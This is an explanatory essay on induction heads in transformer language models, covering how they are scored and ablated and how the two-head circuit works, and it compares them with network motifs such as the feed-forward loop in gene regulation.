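# Induction heads as a network motif with a functional explanation

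## What an induction head is and how it is measured

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied them in very small transformers with two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of what language models of any size learn from the text in their prompt. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for the smallest models and as mainly correlational for large ones.

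### Tokens, loss and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, "Ralph" is one token when a space comes before it, but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The tokens so far make up the context. The model uses the context to compute a score, called a logit, for every token on the list, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

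Loss measures how wrong a prediction was. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −log *p*, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 nats if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 10.8 nats if it gave every GPT-2 token the same probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the average loss over billions of tokens. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can run the same test on each one to find out when a component or an ability appeared.

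The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer reads the running vector at each position and adds its result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, an early layer's output stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

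A typical layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it. Softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, transforms the average and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two circuits that can be studied independently, and an induction head needs both to work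 correctly.

### The induction rule

The rule itself is short. If B followed A earlier in the context and A appears again, predict B.

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions "Mrs Dursley", so when "Mrs" comes up again, the induction rule predicts "Dursley". It would do the same for a surname that never occurred in the training data. The rule fails when a repeated word is followed by something new. The same paragraph has "Mrs Dursley" twice and then, for the first time, "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting this "Mrs Potter" during the short stretch of training in which induction heads formed, and much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which the text repeats.

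A model can also predict the next token correctly from memorised statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack", without using any earlier context. One-layer transformers can do a crude kind of copying, in which a head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and makes it more likely, but they cannot check which token preceded that earlier one. An induction head can, because a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before it.

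### Scoring a head

Elhage and colleagues could confirm what their heads were doing by analysing the weights directly. This is much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a definition by behaviour. An induction head is a head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came right after the earlier occurrence of the current token.
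- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Under this definition, a head qualifies by its behavior on the test, regardless of whether a previous-token head or some other wiring produces that behavior.

The test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens to rule out a cruder kind of copying that involves no matching. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" simply because surnames tend to follow "Mrs". In a random sequence, no token is a plausible successor to any other, so the repetition is the only clue. Because the test text is so unlike real text, a high score shows that a head can follow the induction rule, but not how often it does so in a novel or a computer program.

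The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it for a sequence of *s* random tokens that then repeats without its last token:

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Here $A^{(h)}_{j,k}$ is the attention weight that head *h*, at position *j*, places on position *k*. Position *s + i* holds the second copy of token *i*, and position *i + 1* holds the token that came after the first copy. Take *s* = 5 and the sequence A B C D E A B C D, and suppose a head has these attention weights:

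| Current token | Token after the earlier match | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (position 6) | B (position 2) | 0.9 |
| B (position 7) | C (position 3) | 0.8 |
| C (position 8) | D (position 4) | 0.9 |
| D (position 9) | E (position 5) | 0.6 |

The weights sum to 3.2, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.14 on this sequence. With fifty random tokens instead of five, it would score about 0.014, so real matching is much easier to distinguish from chance on longer sequences.

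Scores from different papers are not quite comparable because the test sequences differ. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat 50 tokens once and average over 1,000 such sequences. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens, repeated once. Olsson and colleagues also begin each sequence with a special start marker, because an induction head that finds no match tends to attend to the first token. Without the marker, some heads that did match prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores.

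To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues convert a head's output directly into changes in the logits, keep only the increases, and compute what share of the total increase goes to the attended token. The score runs from −1, where the head raises only other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the attended one. Copying and prefix-matching scores tend to correlate, but one head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching and just 0.20 on copying. The way copying is measured may partly explain this gap. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a closely related measure captures only the direct path from a head to the logits and misses how later layers use the head's output.

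Aoyama and colleagues found the two kinds of score so highly correlated in their models that they mostly report only prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt also identify induction heads by attention alone. So in much of the later literature, "induction head" in practice means a head with a high prefix-matching score.

The score a head needs to count as an induction head is a matter of convention, because the scores form a continuum. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, on test sequences of 128 tokens. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, which comes to about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. The choice affects any claim that induction heads are everywhere, because every model has a top 2%, even if none of its heads do any matching. Only a fixed threshold or a look at the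 scores themselves can reveal a model without induction heads.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning occurs when a model uses information in the prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two quite different ways, and Yin and Steinhardt think this difference explains much of the apparent conflict between their results and earlier ones.

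One measure is the token-loss difference, the loss at the 50th token of the context minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A larger value means that the extra 450 tokens of context helped more. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the measure as an "in-context learning score", subtracted the other way round, so in older graphs the score falls as in-context learning improves. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices did not change their conclusions. By token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is near the end of their 512-token samples. In their models with at least two layers, the difference settled at roughly 0.4 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape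 In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) still uses the measure, but averages over positions 40–60 and 490–510 to reduce noise.

The in-context learning score is a difference between losses early and late in a sequence, so it can rise even when a model predicts worse. Olsson and colleagues saw it rise when they removed most attention heads other than induction heads. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from context, so context appears to help more when the model loses some of that knowledge. Kapl and colleagues report a similar result in a model that runs some of its layers twice. It gained more from context than an ordinary model of the same depth, but its loss was still higher at the end of the sequence.

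The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly after seeing examples of the task in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt use 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, and each prompt has ten solved examples followed by one query. Few-shot accuracy is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning, but it depends on which tasks are chosen, whereas the token-loss difference covers whatever is in the text.

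Few-shot tasks divide further into extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, and abstractive tasks, where it is not. Şahin and colleagues give an example of each. In the extractive example, the model should complete "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" with "pen", the first word of the new list. In the abstractive example, it should complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", which it can only get from what it learned in training.

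Abstractive tasks are the natural test of whether induction heads do anything beyond copying. But if a task has only a few possible answers, the right one will often appear among the examples by chance, and a model can score by repeating answers from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues therefore also test with prompts that exclude every example sharing the correct answer. In extractive tasks, the literal induction rule can give the wrong answer even when the right one is in the prompt. In the "pen" example, the last token is a colon and the token after the previous colon was "foil", so the rule incorrectly predicts "foil".

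### Removing a head

Kapl and colleagues note that a high prefix-matching score does not establish that a head matters to the model. To test whether it does, researchers ablate the head (remove its output) and measure how the loss or accuracy changes.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Olsson and colleagues compare it to a knockout experiment in genetics and distinguish two versions. A full ablation lets the change affect everything downstream. A pattern-preserving ablation first runs the intact model and records where every head attends, then runs the model again with the chosen head zeroed and every head's attention weights fixed at their recorded values. Most of their published results use the second version. It suits induction heads because their output directly affects the prediction. It would badly understate the importance of a previous-token head, which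 mainly contributes by influencing where a later head attends, because the fixed weights preserve that influence.

Replacing a head's output with zeros may disrupt later layers even if the head carried no useful information, because those layers were trained with a head that always added something. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with the head's average over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever was specific to the current text. Yin and Steinhardt prefer it for this reason, although their findings also held under other methods. The name is not fully standard. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses "mean ablation" for setting a head's attention scores to their mean, which is a different intervention.

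Results from any ablation method need a baseline, because removing any fifty heads will do some damage. The usual baseline is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because if two heads do the same job, the model may still perform well when only one is removed.

Ablation has a further limit, whatever baseline is used. It tests what a finished model loses without a part, but a part can be useful without existing because it is useful. Documents repeat themselves, copying lowers the loss, and training favors whatever lowers the loss, so it is easy to infer that induction heads exist because they are useful. The question is whether they are in fact a recurring structure that exists because models need to copy from context.

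## What makes a recurring structure a motif

Biologists faced a similar question in 2002, when they had good maps of which genes control which others in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. The map can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from each of these genes to every gene it controls. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) collected 577 such interactions and searched them for small, recurring wiring patterns. They called these patterns network motifs, extending a term biologists already used for recurring stretches in genetic sequences.

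### Counting patterns against chance

Any large network contains a few copies of many small patterns, so a raw count doesn't show whether a pattern is unusually common. To test this, Shen-Orr and colleagues compared the real network with 1,000 randomised ones. The biocircuits course chapter *Analysis of feedforward loops* describes the randomisation as cutting every arrow in half and joining each loose tail to a randomly chosen head. Every gene keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing arrows. Without this constraint, a pattern could look special merely because a few genes control very many others.

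The standard score is the excess over chance, measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \bar{N}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

The coherent feed-forward loop occurred 34 times in *E. coli* and an average of 4.4 times in the randomised networks, with a standard deviation of 3. That gives a *z*-score of about 10.

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs: Simple Building Blocks of Complex Networks*, then applied the method well beyond genes. Three nodes can be connected by arrows in 13 different ways, and feed-forward loops of all kinds stood out in several networks that process information:

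| Network | Feed-forward loops | Randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Genes of *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| Genes of yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
| An electronic logic chip | 424 | 2 ± 2 |

The loop was only modestly more common in the worm than chance would predict, and it was rarer than chance would predict in food webs, where arrows run from predator to prey. Milo and colleagues concluded that motifs reflect the process that produced each kind of network. They also conceded that their method would miss important patterns that occur only a few times.

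### The feed-forward loop

A feed-forward loop has three genes. X controls Y, and X and Y both control Z. In the best-known version, all three interactions are activating and Z needs both X and Y to turn on (an AND gate).

Suppose a signal switches X on. X acts on Z immediately, but Z stays off because there is no Y protein yet. Y has to build up first. In the model that Shen-Orr and colleagues used, with time in protein lifetimes and Y measured as a fraction of its maximum, the level of Y after X comes on is

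$$Y(t) = 1 - e^{-t}$$

If Z needs Y to reach half its maximum, Z switches on only at *t* = ln 2, or about 0.69 lifetimes. A signal that ends sooner has no effect on Z. When a longer signal ends, the AND gate loses one of its inputs and production of Z stops at once, even though plenty of Y remains.

A simple chain, in which X controls Y and only Y controls Z, would also ignore brief signals. But after a long signal ended, Y would take 0.69 lifetimes to fall below half its maximum, and the cell would keep making Z until then. The direct arrow from X to Z removes this lag. The proposed function therefore explains every arrow in the loop, including the direct one, which at first seems redundant.

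This response had only been derived mathematically until Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon measured it in living cells in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003). They used the genes with which *E. coli* digests the sugar arabinose, which form a feed-forward loop, and tracked their activity with a fluorescent protein. The genes responded about 20 minutes late when the signalling molecule cAMP appeared and without delay when it disappeared. The delay is on the same timescale as the stray pulses of cAMP that occur when the bacteria move between growth conditions.

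To explain why the loop is there, biologists add an evolutionary argument. *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain* (Qian, Hintze and Adami, 2010) states that evolution preferentially maintains the patterns that help an organism function. The argument has some force in gene networks. A few mutations can destroy the site where a transcription factor binds, which removes an arrow from the network, so useless arrows should not last long. Different organisms also often control similar genes through feed-forward loops built from unrelated transcription factors. If the organisms had inherited one ancestral loop, these factors should be related too, so evolution seems to have arrived at the same wiring many times.

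### From genes to neural networks

Chris Olah and colleagues brought the idea to neural-network research in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020), a study of image-recognition networks. They proposed that a network's features, such as the detection of a curve at a certain angle, connect into circuits that people can understand. They also suggested that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called this universality and presented it as speculative.

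Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, credit Olah and colleagues with the term "motif" and formally define it as a repeated pattern of features or circuits that emerges across different models and tasks. Their examples include induction circuits and the curve detectors in vision models. They also distinguish a strong and a weak hypothesis of universality. The strong hypothesis is that the same core circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways on similar data. The weak hypothesis is that models converge on analogous solutions, but the circuits that implement them can vary with the architecture or even the random starting weights. The evidence they review supports only the weak hypothesis.

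The meaning of "motif" changed as the term moved from biology to interpretability. Shen-Orr and colleagues define a motif as a pattern that recurs within one network more often than in randomised versions of it. Bereska and Gavves instead require recurrence across separately trained networks, so a circuit that occurs once in each model can qualify. Their definition also leaves out function, although they expect motifs to reveal common computational strategies. Biologists still tend to include function. For example, the 2026 review *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* describes motifs as recurrent and functionally significant.

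The biologists' count needs adapting here because every attention head can read from all earlier layers. The diagram of possible connections is therefore the same before and after training, and only the strengths of the connections change. Rewiring the arrows at random makes little sense in this case, and the nearest equivalent would be a model whose weights are still random.

Researchers can retrain a neural network from a new random start, whereas biologists can rarely rerun evolution. If the same circuit forms each time, it probably didn't arise by chance. But these runs are less independent than they seem, because most language models share the transformer design, the goal of predicting the next token and much of their training text. A structure that appears in all of them could result from any of these shared features.

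### Two senses of function

"Function" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about motifs turns on the ambiguity. Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of it.

Robert Cummins, in "Functional Analysis" (1975), treated a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function in circulation is to pump, because pumping is how it helps move blood around the body. This kind of function, called causal-role function, depends on which capacity one wants to explain, and identifying it doesn't require knowing how the part came to exist.

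Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) defines a part's function as an effect of the part that explains why the part is there. Hearts make a thumping sound that helps doctors, but thumping is not their function, because it doesn't explain why hearts are there. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) ties this explanation to a history of copying. On this account, a heart's function is what earlier hearts did that led to more hearts, so a malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Effects that explain a part's presence in this way are called selected-effect functions.

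The feed-forward loop shows how easily the first sense can be mistaken for the second. Mangan and colleagues established the loop's causal role by showing that the arabinose genes respond with a delay. The claim that the loop exists *because* it filters signals is about evolution, and measurements on living cells can't settle it alone. Similarly, ablation can establish the causal role of induction heads, but why they exist is a question about training.

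### Can gradient descent play the part of selection?

Training favours useful changes in a language model, even though the model has no ancestors that survived by copying well. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a head attends slightly more than chance to the token after an earlier match, and this slightly improves the model's predictions. The next update will tend to strengthen the weights responsible. After many updates the head matches well, partly because weaker versions of the same behaviour lowered the loss, which is close to Wright's formula.

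There is a further parallel in models trained with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

where θ is a weight, *L* the loss, η the size of the step and λ the strength of the decay. A weight with no effect on the loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ each time. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, it falls to about 5% of its starting value after 100,000 steps. A weight can settle at a value other than zero only where ∂*L*/∂θ = −λθ, which means that shrinking it further would increase the loss. Weight decay thus does roughly what mutation does to useless arrows in a gene network. Structures that persist through long training probably still help.

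The analogy is weaker in other respects. Natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which leave more copies than others. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, replacing each version with the next, so versions don't compete or reproduce. Millikan's account fits this poorly because it depends on copying. Wright's fits better, since it requires only that the effect help explain why the part is there.

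A more practical difficulty is that the gradient adds up all of a weight's effects on the loss. If a head does two useful things, training may preserve it for either or both, and we cannot tell which from its survival alone. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* describes the same problem in biology. Even if a motif became common because selection favored one of its functions, biologists could never tell which function from how often the motif occurs.

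Whether a structure becomes a motif depends on the system's history as well as the structure's usefulness. Tian and Zafarani (2024), in *Higher-Order Networks Representation and Learning*, describe a simulation that evolved randomly wired logic circuits towards a goal. When the goal was always (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), evolution was slow and the circuits had less pronounced motifs. When the goal switched every 20 rounds between this formula and one with OR in place of AND, the circuits found perfect solutions within a few rounds of each switch. Both groups had to solve the first formula, but their wiring differed because one group had also evolved towards the second, so knowing what a system needs to compute is not enough to predict its structure.

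### Two objections from biology

Biologists have disputed how much motifs explain, and one objection is that the same wiring can do different things. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, studied the bi-fan, a four-gene pattern in which X and Y each control both Z and W. They modelled it with about 30 differential equations and tested five variants, based on bi-fans found in yeast, under steady signals and hour-long pulses. One variant passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. Another worked as an AND gate, and a third worked as an OR gate even though it had the same arrows, all activating. They found no characteristic behaviour for the bi-fan.

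The feed-forward loop has this problem too. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the loop switches on at once and off after a delay, the reverse of the behaviour described above. *E. coli* has such a loop among the genes for its flagella, the rotating tails it swims with. The loop keeps these genes active for about an hour after the signal stops.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that wiring does determine some properties if function is defined at a higher level. They examined all 104 distinct three-node motifs in a simplified model where each gene is either on or off, and measured how complex each motif's dynamics can be and how varied its repeating cycles are. This supports a link between form and function, but the link is fairly abstract, so a biologist who wants to know whether a circuit filters out brief signals still needs to know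 its gates and thresholds.

Richer descriptions of the wiring help more. Qian and colleagues labelled each neuron in the worm as sensory, motor or an interneuron, which connects other neurons. A chain of three neurons is unremarkable when all neurons are treated as alike. With the labels, the chain from sensory neuron to interneuron to motor neuron became the most overrepresented three-neuron pattern. The labels also make its likely role obvious, which is to relay information from the senses to the muscles.

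The objection applies in reverse to induction heads. Biologists found a wiring pattern and then had to work out what it did. Researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour, which leaves the wiring uncertain.

The other objection is that motifs may be common for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Genomes grow partly by duplication. If X and Y both control Z, and a mutation duplicates Z along with the DNA sites where X and Y bind, the cell now has two genes under the same two regulators. This pattern is a bi-fan, and it arose without being selected for. *Evolving complexity* (2019) argues on such grounds for a serious rethink of selection and design as the main drivers of network evolution. It uses the word "spandrels", after the roughly triangular spaces that may look designed but are a by-product of setting a dome on arches.

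The replies concede part of this. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* used a neutral model, with no selection for motifs, and still obtained many feed-forward loops and bi-fans. But the model could not account for a substantial group of structures in the real bacterium, and these looked adaptive. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, tested the adaptive explanation by simulating evolution. Feed-forward loops evolved readily when selection favoured filtering out short signals, but not in the control runs. This is good evidence that a need for filtering can produce the loop. However, a four-gene "diamond", in which X acts on Z through two intermediate genes, also evolved as a filter, so the same need can produce more than one wiring.

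Recurring structures in transformers could also be by-products. Attention already comes close to looking things up and copying them, so induction heads may form easily in any transformer, whatever its training text requires. Researchers can test this by training a model on text where copying does not improve its predictions, whereas biologists cannot replay the evolution of *E. coli* without stray signals.

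### Four tests

A motif in the full sense is a recurring structure that is there because of what it computes. Calling induction heads a motif in this sense requires evidence on four points.

1. Recurrence. The structure forms in models that different groups trained from different random starts, and ideally with different designs and data. The researchers must also use a criterion that a model could fail, such as a fixed prefix-matching score.
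2. Wiring. The same connections recur, and not only the same behaviour. For the standard induction circuit, this means an earlier previous-token head whose output the induction head uses to find its match. If a model follows the induction rule by some other route, as the state-space model Mamba does without any attention heads, that is evidence that the behaviour is widespread but not that the circuit is.
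3. Need. There is a computational problem that one can define without mentioning the circuit, and the wiring solves it. The feed-forward loop passes because "ignore brief signals but stop promptly" is such a problem and each arrow contributes to the solution. The candidate for induction heads is predicting the rest of a sequence that has already begun to repeat.
4. Explanation. The structure is there because it meets that need. The most direct evidence comes from changing the need and training again: if copying from context stops being useful and the heads form anyway, then the need to copy does not explain them.

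## How the two-head circuit works and why it needs two layers

To follow the induction rule, an attention head has to find a token by what came before it. But the vector the model starts with at each position, the token's embedding, doesn't contain information about the preceding token. In "A B C A", nothing in the embedding of B indicates that B followed an A. The standard induction circuit solves this problem with two heads in different layers.

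### From predecessor to prediction

First, at every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B then holds the information that its own token is B and that the previous token was A. The stream has room for both because it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a head typically works with only 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can therefore write to separate subspaces (sets of directions within the stream) and hardly interfere with each other.

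The induction head is in a later layer and computes its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at B therefore represents A. The query represents the current token, which is also A, so it matches that key and the head attends to B. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, meaning that an earlier head's output helps form a later head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values.

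The head then copies B. Its values come from the token at the attended position, so its output raises B's logit. B's identity determines what the head adds to the prediction but doesn't affect where the head attends.

The two heads cannot be in the same layer, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them has written to it.

Suppose each token in the earlier example, "A B C A", is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that the induction head gives every match a score of 4 and everything else 0.

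| Position | Token | Token before it | Score for the query A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A (current) | C | 0 | 0.017 |

Softmax turns the scores into weights, so the attention on B is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+3} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.95$$

If the output matrix then multiplies everything by 5, B's logit rises by 4.7, A's by 0.2 and C's by 0.1.

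A score of 4 would be far too low in a long text. With one match among 1,000 positions, B would get only 5% of the attention, and the match would have to score about 9.9 to get 95%. An induction head that works over long contexts must therefore score a match far above other positions. Without a match, the head in this example would spread its attention evenly and copy an average of the whole context. Trained heads avoid this because they attend to the first token by default, and its value vector is so small that they add almost nothing.

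### The same circuit as a matrix

Elhage and colleagues write each contribution to an attention score as a product of three parts. The first describes how information moves between positions on the query side, the second does the same for the key side, and the third describes how the two sides combine. The contribution that makes an induction head is

$$\text{Id} \otimes h_{\text{prev}} \otimes W$$

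Id is the identity, so the query information stays where it is. The middle part, *h*<sub>prev</sub>, is the previous-token head's attention pattern, which moves key information forward by one position. *W* is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It contains a score for each pairing of a current token with a predecessor. If *t<sub>i</sub>* is the one-hot vector of the token at position *i*, and the previous-token head attends perfectly, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* is

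$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

The factors in the product for *W*, read from right to left, correspond to three steps. The model embeds the predecessor, the previous-token head copies that embedding into a new subspace, and the induction head compares the result with the embedding of the current token. In the example above, every diagonal entry of *W* is 4 and every other entry is 0.

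A real *W* is not so clean, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of *W* is a weighted combination of tokens that *W* maps onto a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If λ is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to match one another, as an induction head requires. A random matrix has positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure. The summary statistic is

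$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

This statistic is close to 0 for a random matrix and 1 if every eigenvalue is positive. It also tests for copying when applied to the matrix that converts an attended token into changes in the logits.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, every induction head scored near the maximum on both matching and copying. The matching result is more informative because copying is common. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had copying matrices by this measure. They considered whether the matching result was circular, since they had selected these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. But strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues instead of the mostly positive ones they found.

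Positive eigenvalues are not quite proof of matching or copying. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the −1 on its diagonal means that the second token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat the statistic as strong evidence of copying on average.

Olsson and colleagues used a related measure to compare wiring with behaviour. For each head, they combined the *W* matrices from all earlier heads, giving more weight to those that behaved like previous-token heads, and added up the eigenvalues. In their small models, this sum correlated well with the prefix-matching score, so heads that pass the behavioural test there tend to have the standard wiring.

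In a very small model, researchers can read the whole circuit from the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. The model saw a list of items with labels and had to give the label of an item that appeared again. The vocabulary had only 32 tokens, so they could rewrite each weight matrix in terms of individual tokens and positions. A single diagonal line dominated each matrix. The diagonal in the first layer linked every position to the one before it. The diagonal in the second layer linked the current token to the same token as retrieved by the first layer, and the diagonal in the output matrix linked the retrieved label to itself.

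### How much of a trained head the circuit explains

Finding the expected pattern in the weights does not establish that a head's usefulness comes from that pattern. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported a more direct test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood trained two-layer models without MLPs and reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The researchers then replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's usefulness remained:

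$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here *L* is the loss with the head removed, with its pattern idealised, or with the model intact.

Forcing the previous-token head to attend to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so the head does almost exactly what its name suggests. Restricting the induction head's attention to the first token and exact matches of the induction rule recovered about 65%. Letting the pattern also favour places where the last two tokens matched, as in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's benefit therefore came from attention that even the extended pattern missed.

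Redwood's later post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, gave the standard account a harder test. The model had two layers with eight heads each, including two induction heads, and the researchers tested it on contexts that ended in a token after which induction tends to help. Its loss was 0.160, and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text as input. The researchers then gave the induction heads the original text only through the connections in the standard account, and the random text through every other connection.

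| Connections that carried the right text | Share of the loss difference restored |
|---|---|
| Values: only from the attended token's embedding | 90% |
| Keys: only from the token before, through the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries: only from the current token's embedding | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The 35% is compatible with Scherlis's 99% because Scherlis idealised one attention pattern at a time and left everything else intact, while the later test also cut every additional source of information.

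Some of those additional sources complicate the rule. The heads did better when their queries and keys could use the last three tokens, which fits the earlier finding that they match on more than one token. Other sources only change how the model represents the current token. Several first-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the token itself because all copies have the same embedding. The induction head then uses the result in its query. A revised account with both additions restored 86%. This evidence suggests that the standard circuit describes the right algorithm but omits many of the connections that implement it.

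Elhage and colleagues came to a similar view of their own model after finding a bug in the code that generated one diagram. The original diagram showed the induction heads reading from a single first-layer head. In the corrected version, two of them also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

First-layer heads might also help the prediction directly, rather than through the induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in a two-layer model trained on an artificial task by removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping their influence on the second layer. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads had contributed directly earlier in training, but by the end nearly all of their contribution came through the second layer.

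### Why one attention layer struggles

The induction rule predicts the token that followed the earlier A, which is B in "A B D C A" and C in "D B A C A". But both sequences have B at position 2, C at position 4, and A as the current token at position 5.

In a single-layer model, the score for B depends only on the current token, on B and on their positions. All of these are the same in both sequences, so the score is the same too, and so is the score for C. The ratio of attention between them is

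$$\frac{\text{attention on B}}{\text{attention on C}} = e^{s_B - s_C}$$

A head that puts ten times as much attention on B as on C in the first sequence must therefore do the same in the second, where C is correct. A previous-token head in an earlier layer solves this problem. B's key then holds A in the first sequence and D in the second, while C's key holds D in the first and A in the second. With the scores from the earlier example, the induction head puts 55 times as much attention on B as on C in the first sequence, and 55 times as much on C as on B in the second.

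The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had a related weakness with ordinary phrases. If a head attending to "keep" makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely, it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. The head cannot treat the three words as a unit, because one matrix links "keep" to the current word and a separate one links it to the next word.

One layer could still implement the induction rule in principle. One head could output the position of the earlier A, other heads could output which token was at each position, and an MLP could look up the answer. But the model would then have to encode the entire sequence in the vector at the final position.

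### A lower bound on size

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that any one-layer solution has to pay roughly this price. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, embedding dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision does this correctly for every sequence of length *n* over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

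$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

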